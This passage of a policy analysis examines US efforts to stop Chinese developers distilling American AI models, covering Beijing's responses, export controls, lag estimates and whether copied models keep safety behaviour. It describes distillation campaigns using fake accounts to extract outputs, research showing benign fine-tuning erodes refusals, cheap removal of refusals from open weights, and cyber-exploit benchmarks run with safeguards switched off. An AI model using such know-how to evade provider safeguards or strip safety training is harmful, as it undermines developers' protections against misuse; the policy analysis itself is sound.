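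The strongest warning came on 9 September, a day after US agencies accused six Chinese developers of industrial-scale distillation. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies, but also offered talks. It accused Washington of double standards because American companies distil Chinese models. American companies do this, but developers such as DeepSeek publish their models under licences that allow it. The ministry did not address the fake accounts, which are the stronger part of the American case.

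In October China protested again, about an order that US civilian agencies stop using Chinese AI and about new sanctions on Chinese companies. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports another promise of "all necessary measures", without naming any. The sanctions hit five companies linked to a former Google engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and were not about distillation.

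China's government also promotes distillation at home, in its January guidance on AI in manufacturing. A factory that wants a small, cheap model can legally distil one from Qwen or DeepSeek, so the guidance is poor evidence that Beijing directs the copying of American models. It does suggest that Beijing would not agree to restrict the technique itself, so a deal between the two governments would have to address false identities and stolen access.

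### China's own export controls

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of controlled exports, 23 of them in AI. China would ban the export of 14 and require licences for 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The bans would cover large models trained on the country's most sensitive data, and AI agents built for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

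The licence requirement has a wider reach. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), it would apply to the core technology of any large model that was trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten best. The draft exempts technology that is already public. The table applies these rules to four models that 荣 discusses.

| Model | Parameters | Weights published? | Likely effect of the draft |
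|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Over 2 trillion | Yes | Exempt |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max | Over 2 trillion | An open version exists | Open version exempt |
| Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 | Over 2 trillion | No | Needs a licence |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | Yes | Exempt, though it ranks in the top ten |

Foreign customers could still use ERNIE 5.0, because the draft does not cover access through APIs, websites and apps. But Baidu would need a licence to sell the technology, license it to a foreign company or install the model on computers abroad. The draft resembles the Biden administration's diffusion rule, which also had a threshold of 10^26 operations and exempted open weights.

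It is less clear how the rules would treat a large model whose weights nobody has published yet. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source exports. This suggests that Moonshot might need permission before it first releases a successor to Kimi K3. Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, and companies have had to register certain transfers abroad since the draft appeared.

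Although the draft came five weeks after the September warning, most of the evidence suggests that it is not the promised countermeasure. It also covers solar power and biotechnology, and Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* describes it as routine and not directed at any country. 荣 traces the AI controls largely to Manus, a start-up that developed an AI agent in China. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta. Chinese authorities blocked the sale in April 2026 to keep technology from leaving China, which they would have wanted to do even if Anthropic had not been closing accounts.

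Beijing had considered much stricter measures than those in the October draft. Over about a month in early summer, the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, possibly including open ones. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that officials also talked about treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences. Two people familiar with the talks said officials feared Washington might use Claude Mythos against China. The draft's exemptions could still change before it becomes final.

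If Beijing kept its best models at home, American companies that build on Chinese weights would suffer first. Nearly 200 US start-ups have asked their government not to cut off their access to Chinese models, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. But Chinese developers would also lose foreign users, and American open-weight models would face less competition.

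### Would Chinese developers build more for themselves?

A developer that can copy cheaply has little reason to pay for its own training data, practice problems and checking tools. If American companies block the copying, it has to invest in them. Those investments last, and after a few years the developer might be stronger than if it had kept copying. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University made part of this argument when they warned that too much distillation could stifle original work.

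Their warning is an opinion, though, and there is little other direct evidence. Moonshot's behaviour so far suggests the opposite. When OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became harder to copy, it reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's. A developer will feel the push only once it has no good American model left to copy, so a rule covering all US providers would be more likely to backfire in this way than separate company policies.

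A rough calculation shows what has to be true for the push to outweigh the delay:

years to break even = months lost at the start ÷ months gained per year from the new investment.

To use invented figures, suppose a cut-off sets a developer back two months, and investing in its own data and methods then gains it half a month a year. The developer would make up the lost time in four years. But some of that investment would have happened anyway. If three quarters of it would have, the cut-off is responsible for a gain of only an eighth of a month a year, and making up the lost time takes 16 years. Anyone who expects the next few years of AI development to matter most should care more about the initial two-month delay than the later gains.

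China sought self-reliance before these measures. In 2017 its government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and in April 2025 Xi Jinping called for self-reliance in AI at a meeting of the Communist Party's leadership. US chip controls have also pushed China towards self-reliance since 2022. So most of the drive towards independence comes from sources other than Anthropic's terms or OpenAI's hidden reasoning.

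That reply is more convincing for the government than for companies. Alibaba's researchers were training models on GPT-4 outputs the month Xi gave that speech, because it was cheaper than the alternatives. National plans had not stopped them, but a cut-off might. The added push is probably real but small, and it would take years to affect follower lag.

### Where Chinese users go

The restrictions can also send Chinese users to domestic products, whose developers then earn more money and learn from more real tasks. For example, when Alibaba banned Claude Code at work in July 2026, it told staff to use its own coding tool, Qoder, according to *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (AsiaOne, 2026). *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (Shen, 2026) reports that the company classed Claude Code as "high-risk" software.

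The hidden code that prompted the ban added subtle markers to prompts sent to Anthropic. An Anthropic employee said it was meant partly to protect against distillation. This defence therefore gave Alibaba a security reason for a ban that also suited its business. But Alibaba may have wanted its staff to stop using the tool anyway, because Anthropic had accused it only weeks earlier of the largest known campaign against Claude.

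Chinese commentators also point to demand abroad. Chen and Li cite figures from OpenRouter, an American model router, showing that by early September Chinese models had been used more than American ones for 19 weeks in a row. Those figures have little bearing on this argument, because OpenRouter's customers are spread around the world and can buy American models freely. They are presumably choosing Chinese models for their price and quality.

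The best reply is that Anthropic never sold Claude in mainland China, so it had few lawful customers there to lose, and the money that moved to Chinese developers was small compared with what they raise from investors. If Qoder is worse than Claude Code, switching will also slow Alibaba's engineers until Qoder improves, and slower AI research at Alibaba is close to what US policymakers want. But Qoder's gain from having thousands of demanding users inside the company could eventually outweigh that loss. Alibaba has published nothing that would allow a comparison of the two effects.

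### Retaliation in other trade

China could respond by restricting something American industry needs, as it has before. On 29 September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended its Entity List rules to companies majority-owned by listed ones. Ten days later China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, which are metals used in motors, magnets and weapons. After Trump and Xi met at the end of October, both governments suspended these measures for a year. The main US bill against copying would have officials consider adding copiers' majority-owned affiliates to the Entity List, so it could provoke a similar reaction.

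The two governments now have more to lose. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and they have agreed on a framework for US$30 billion of tariff reductions, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). If China retaliated, carmakers and farmers would probably lose money because of a policy that mainly benefits AI companies.

So far Beijing has kept the dispute over AI and chips separate from trade. Washington announced tighter chip restrictions on 16 November, and three days later Trump and Xi held a friendly meeting in Shenzhen. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said that progress is easier on farm trade than on AI or chips, which gives both leaders a reason to set AI aside. However, the meeting is only weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to sanctions on Alibaba, which Washington has not tried.

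The risk of Chinese retaliation depends heavily on whether the US government or a company acts. The ministry's September warning was about actions by "the U.S. side" to suppress Chinese companies, which most naturally means the government. Beijing has not threatened trade measures over Anthropic hiding Claude's reasoning, and it would probably not restrict rare earths because OpenAI had closed some accounts. The risk of retaliation therefore weighs against sanctions and Entity List additions, but hardly at all against companies' own defences.

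### Talking about AI safety

Chinese experts quoted by Chen and Li argue that mistrust could spread from commerce to safety testing and exchanges between research institutions. This is plausible, because officials who accuse each other of theft have less reason to share what they know about a dangerous model, and researchers may avoid contacts that could look like a leak. However, the article's main example is a report that Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test its latest model before release, which concerns relations between an American company and a US ally rather than between the US and China.

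Events after the accusation also count against the argument. In late September, less than three weeks after the US agencies' advisory, the US and China agreed to start a regular dialogue on AI's risks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from both sides. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

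An agreement to talk is only a modest achievement. In mid-November the next exchange was still due, and neither side had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The copying dispute could also crowd out safety within the dialogue. When China's commerce ministry protested in October, it urged Washington to make good use of the same mechanism, and time spent on sanctions would leave less for discussing what to do if a model escapes its developer's control.

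### Do safeguards survive copying?

American companies give safety as a reason to stop distillation. In February Anthropic wrote that illicitly distilled models "are unlikely to retain" the protections that keep Claude from helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks, but it offered no test of this claim. A model trained on Claude's outputs might instead pick up some of Claude's good behaviour. If so, cutting Chinese developers off from Claude could leave their models less safe.

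Anthropic's account monitoring and request filters clearly can't transfer to a copied model, because they run on Anthropic's own systems and a copier gets only the text the model produces. Experiments can test whether a model trained on that text learns to refuse dangerous requests, and several have looked at parts of that question.

In 2023 Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained version of Meta's Llama 2 on the Alpaca data, a set of ordinary instructions answered by an OpenAI model. The share of harmful requests that the Llama model carried out rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. The fine-tuning weakened its existing safety training, even though the answers were harmless and came from a fairly safe model.

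The same year, Bianchi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama models on Alpaca data, but added a few hundred unsafe requests paired with safe answers written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Safety examples amounting to only 3% of the data made the models substantially safer. A student model can therefore learn to refuse from its teacher, but only if the copier sends the teacher the kinds of requests that the teacher refuses.

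Traits can also spread through training data in which a reader wouldn't notice them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues made a teacher model prefer owls, had it generate only sequences of numbers, and found that a student model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student started from different base models. A Chinese developer training its own base model on Claude's answers is therefore unlikely to pick up Claude's character by this route.

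The campaigns Anthropic describes concentrated on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, where Claude rarely has reason to refuse a request. Given these results, Anthropic is probably right that copied models don't inherit its safeguards. DeepSeek did collect some examples of how a model should behave, but it chose the behavior itself, having Claude answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would satisfy Chinese censors.

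The experiments also give less reason to worry that a cut-off would make Chinese models less safe. A developer that wants its model to refuse dangerous requests needs only a few hundred good examples, which it can write itself or get from an open-weight model in an afternoon. However, the experiments used small student models, and nobody appears to have published the same test on a frontier-sized model trained on millions of Claude's answers. The effect of a cut-off on safety matters less for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can cheaply train it to stop refusing.

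## Have Chinese developers fallen further behind?

As of early December 2026, there is no clear evidence that efforts to stop copying have pushed Chinese developers further behind. Moonshot's newest model was closer to the American frontier when its weights came out in November than its predecessor had been in July. But companies tightened their defences against copying mainly from September, so any effect has had little time to appear. People close to two Chinese developers have since described delays.

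### The gap in points

The longest comparison comes from SCSP, which estimated the gap by eye from a chart of Epoch AI's capabilities index. For 2026 it compared Claude Fable 5, at 163 points, with Kimi K3, at 158. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a gap in points converts very roughly into months:

months = points ÷ 14 × 12.

| Date | US lead in points | Rough equivalent |
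|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 26 | Not meaningful |
| January 2025 | 3 | 2.6 months |
| November 2025 | 9 | 7.7 months |
| Mid-2026 (Fable 5 and Kimi K3) | 5 | 4.3 months |

The conversion fails for 2023. It would turn 26 points into 22 months, but a Chinese model passed GPT-4 after 14.

The American lead tripled during 2025, before most of the defences existed. It then shrank in the first half of 2026, while Anthropic was closing millions of accounts. Neither change fits the idea that the defences drive the gap, but both may be partly noise. scaling01 gives Fable 5 a score of 160, with a likely range of 158 to 165, and Kimi K3 a preliminary 155.5, with a likely range of 153.9 to 158.2, so the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to 11 points. SCSP warns that benchmark data cannot separate Chinese developers' own progress from gains from distillation.

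### Why estimates in months differ

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by three months on average. Its later estimate, for January to May 2026, was four months. In September 2026, it found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3 with closed models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. The figures in days are Raschka's.

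| Test | Model or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI's general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Artificial Analysis' Progress Index | Kimi K3, when its weights came out | 95 days |
| Artificial Analysis' Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro, when its weights came out | 64 days |
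| Artificial Analysis' Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. scaling01 put Kimi K3 about a month and a half behind on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, where agentic tasks and short programming problems made up 58% of the weighting. On Epoch AI's index, which adjusts for the difficulty of each benchmark, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Moonshot had concentrated on the kind of work that the first index weights heavily.

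The lag also depends on which release date is used. Raschka counts from the day a model's weights become public, but Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 12 days before it published the weights. Counting from 23 October reduces the lag from 64 days to 52. Raschka also measures the best open-weight model on a single day, while Epoch AI averages over several months.

A follower's lag grows by a day every day until it releases something better. Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 to 93 days behind in 29 days, although nothing about the model had changed. If L is the lag on the day of release and T is the time until the next release,

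average lag = L + T ÷ 2.

A developer that starts two months behind and releases a model every six months is therefore five months behind on average.

Score comparisons can change even faster. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that when the model went on sale, it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, three points below Claude Opus 5.5 and above every other American model. Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. American companies had released stronger models in the meantime, and Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests in this index, so the wider gap is not evidence that Moonshot slowed down. Caixin Global (2026) cites a Stanford finding that only 2.7% separated the top American and Chinese models, but a gap that looks small as a percentage can still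 take months to close.

### What Reuters reported in November

On 26 November Reuters reported that American companies' safeguards against distillation had slowed Chinese AI development. According to the version in The Business Times, two people familiar with Z.ai said the company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a flagship model with roughly three trillion parameters, in November. Z.ai missed that date, and one of the two people said increasingly effective safeguards were partly responsible. Z.ai had hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but the same person said new American restrictions on computing could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

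Moonshot usually puts out a major release about every six months. People familiar with the company told Reuters that the gap could grow to 12 months or more if it lost its overseas computing entirely. Constantin reports that Kimi K4 would then arrive around the middle of 2027 instead of early that year. The person who blamed safeguards for slowing Moonshot's work apparently did not say by how much.

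| Delay | Reported cause | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.5 misses November | Partly safeguards against distillation | Yes |
| GLM-5.5 slips into 2027 | Computing restrictions | Not yet |
| Moonshot's work slows | Safeguards against distillation | Yes, by an unknown amount |
| Kimi K4 slips to mid-2027 | Complete loss of overseas computing | Not yet |

All of this comes from anonymous sources, and only one person linked GLM-5.5's delay to the safeguards. People close to a company that is behind schedule may prefer to blame Washington or Anthropic rather than its engineers. GLM-5.5 is also about four times the size of the model behind Z.ai's latest release, so it could easily run late for technical reasons.

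Z.ai still launched a model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. It builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and Z.ai says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion parameters. If that is true, GLM-5.4 may already provide most of the benefit Z.ai expected from GLM-5.5's size, and GLM-5.5's delay is weak evidence of how far behind the company is.

### The overseas computing rule

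The restrictions that threaten Kimi K4 come from a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November. Chinese developers had been renting American chips in other countries, which gave them the computing power without importing the chips. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, explains how the rule limits this:

1. A company wants to supply American AI chips to a data centre outside the United States.
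2. It has to look at how much computing power the data centre provides to companies from China and other embargoed countries.
3. If the total exceeds the power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, or 330 of the newer B200s, the supplier needs an export licence.
4. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Counted from 19 November, that period ends on 17 February 2027.

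The rule applies to deliveries of chips, so officials presumably did not need the authority over remote access that Congress has been considering.

The threshold is low for training a large model. DeepSeek's V3 needed about 2.8 million chip-hours on chips similar to the H100. With 750 chips, the run would have taken

2,788,000 ÷ 750 ÷ 24 ≈ 155 days,

compared with 57 days on DeepSeek's own cluster. Kimi K3 has about four times as many parameters as V3 and probably needed much more computing. A developer could rent capacity below the threshold at several data centres, but training one model across distant sites is slower and harder.

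Moonshot is particularly exposed because it rents the computers it trains on. Cornelißen cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to Kimi K3. According to Constantin, Moonshot is now looking for more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai may have an easier time because it has partly switched on a data centre of its own that runs on Chinese chips.

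The forecast of a doubled interval is therefore about computing capacity. Reuters's sources made it conditional on Moonshot losing its overseas capacity, a loss it would face even if Anthropic and OpenAI dropped every safeguard. By the formula above, doubling the interval from six months to 12 would raise Moonshot's average lag by three months and its lag just before each release by six, assuming that each model starts as close to the frontier as before. Smaller releases such as Kimi K3.1 Pro would reduce both lags, and so would a strong model from another Chinese developer if the lag is measured for China as a whole.

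The two causes may reinforce each other. Reinforcement learning can replace some copied answers, but it takes a lot of computing power, so losing American outputs would hurt Moonshot more if it had also lost its rented chips. It would then be hard to tell how much of the delay each loss caused.

### What a sound test would need

Simply comparing the lag before and after a safeguard was introduced would mix the safeguard's effect with the effects of everything else that changed, including chip supplies and when American companies chose to release models. A better test needs four things.

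Companies would have to publish the date on which each safeguard took effect, because a safeguard introduced in September cannot have affected a model trained in August. The models being compared should be similar in size and training, and testers should give them the same private tasks. The tasks should cover some skills that copiers could learn from American models and some that safeguards blocked them from learning. The comparison should also include some developers that relied heavily on the outputs of American models and some that did not.

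The last two conditions make it possible to subtract the other causes:

effect = change in lag where copying was possible − change in lag where it was not.

Suppose Chinese developers used to copy ordinary programming skill, and their lag in it grows from four months to seven after a new safeguard. Over the same period, their lag in a skill they could never copy grows from six months to seven. The safeguard then accounts for (7 − 4) − (7 − 6) = 2 months of the increase in the programming lag, and something else, perhaps a shortage of chips, accounts for the remaining month. The same subtraction works with two groups of developers.

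Even a good design needs enough releases. DeepSeek's R1, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro were 130, 95 and 64 days behind when their weights came out, a standard deviation of 33 days. With three releases before a safeguard and three after it, and the same spread, the standard error of the difference would be

33 × √(2 ÷ 3) ≈ 27 days.

A delay of less than about two months would be hard to distinguish from chance.

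### What public data show so far

Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies in September 2025. Between October 2025 and early 2026, Epoch AI's estimate of the open-weight lag rose by only one month, or one point on its index. Chinese developers improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis' index from around August to October 2025, according to scaling01. They were still collecting outputs from American models on a large scale, so Anthropic's rule would not have had much effect on their training.

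The safeguards of September 2026 were more serious. Besides hiding reasoning better, OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly been giving suspicious requests worse answers or sending them to weaker models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out after this, was 31 days closer to the frontier than Kimi K3 had been, but it is a poor test of the safeguards. According to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), it is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so Moonshot did not have to build a new base model. Moonshot, which reportedly relied on GPT-6 Astra, may also have collected what it needed before OpenAI strengthened its defences.

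Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with hacking, so a developer trying to copy Claude would find few good examples of hacking in its outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse in cyber tests than in general ones. UK AISI and CAISI ran the tests with the American models' safeguards switched off.

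| Test | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score (building exploits for Chrome) | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| ExploitBench tasks where the model gained full control, out of 41 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average progress in a 32-step network attack | Step 28.5 | Step 17 | Step 11 |

The explanation is plausible, but later results make it less convincing. In August, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, and slightly beat Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The ExploitBench score was more than double GLM-5.2's from about two months earlier. On AISI's tests, the cyber lag of open-weight models fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months by June 2026.

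Epoch AI's furniture assembly test is another reason for doubt. Open-weight models were about as far behind on that test as on cybersecurity, even though nobody blocks questions about assembling furniture. Chinese developers may do worse on skills they have not concentrated on, whether or not an American company blocks questions about them.

Claude Mythos Preview, which copiers could not query, is a better case. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026. GLM-5.3, whose weights came out at the end of August, built exploits about as often as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests. Z.ai therefore matched this skill in a little under five months, which is close to the usual lag behind models that Chinese developers could query. This suggests that developers can catch up with a particular model without copying it, at least in one skill. But according to Anthropic, Z.ai copied cyber skills from other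 American models, which may have helped.

General ability probably took longer to match. In July scaling01 projected that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's overall level in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement, with a range of about nine to 14 months. They may have reached it sooner than projected, because scaling01 considered Fable 5 about as capable as Mythos Preview, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 on Raschka's measure by October, six and a half months after Mythos Preview was announced. However, the two estimates use different indexes, and Moonshot could query Fable 5 but not Mythos.

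Comparing developers is harder still, because a company that Anthropic has not accused may have copied without being detected. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, Z.ai and Moonshot both relied on the outputs of American models, and both companies are reportedly running late. Without a similar Chinese developer that did not copy to compare them with, nobody can tell how late they would have been anyway.

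### How much delay can each measure claim?

Researchers at DeepSeek gave the only published estimate of what a complete stop to distillation would do. According to Cornelißen, they told The Information in October that Chinese models' lag might grow from 3–6 months to 9 months, an increase of 3–6 months. The table shows this estimate alongside the other evidence.

| Measure | Delay the evidence supports | Basis |
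|---|---|---|
| Refusing Chinese-controlled customers, and bans before September 2026 | None measured | Lag barely changed, and copying continued |
| Terms against training on outputs | None measured | Chinese developers trained on outputs despite them |
| Hidden reasoning and better detection since September 2026 | Zero to two months, for Z.ai | One person's account of GLM-5.5 |
| Stopping all distillation of US models | Three to six months | DeepSeek researchers' forecast |
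| Fewer US open-weight releases | None now, and at most two to five months in 2024 | Release dates of comparable Chinese models |
| Government accusations, warnings and unpassed bills | None measured | No change in lag that anyone has linked to them |
| Overseas computing rule | Six months or more between Moonshot's releases | Forecast that assumes a complete loss of access |

The safeguards may have delayed developers even where no delay was measured. Having to open a new account or work without a reasoning trace could delay a developer by a few weeks, which no benchmark would reveal. Z.ai's delay was at most two months, the longest possible gap between its November target and the end of the year, and the safeguards were only part of the reason. The reports don't show how much of that part came from hidden reasoning and how much from closing accounts or degrading answers, because companies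 tightened these defences at about the same time.

The DeepSeek researchers probably know better than most outsiders how much their company gains from the outputs of American models. They also had little reason to exaggerate its dependence on them, so their estimate is more credible than a similar one from Anthropic would be. But it is a forecast made before the computing rule, and it assumes that no American model is available. As long as Moonshot can use Google's and Meta's models, the present safeguards should cause a much shorter delay.
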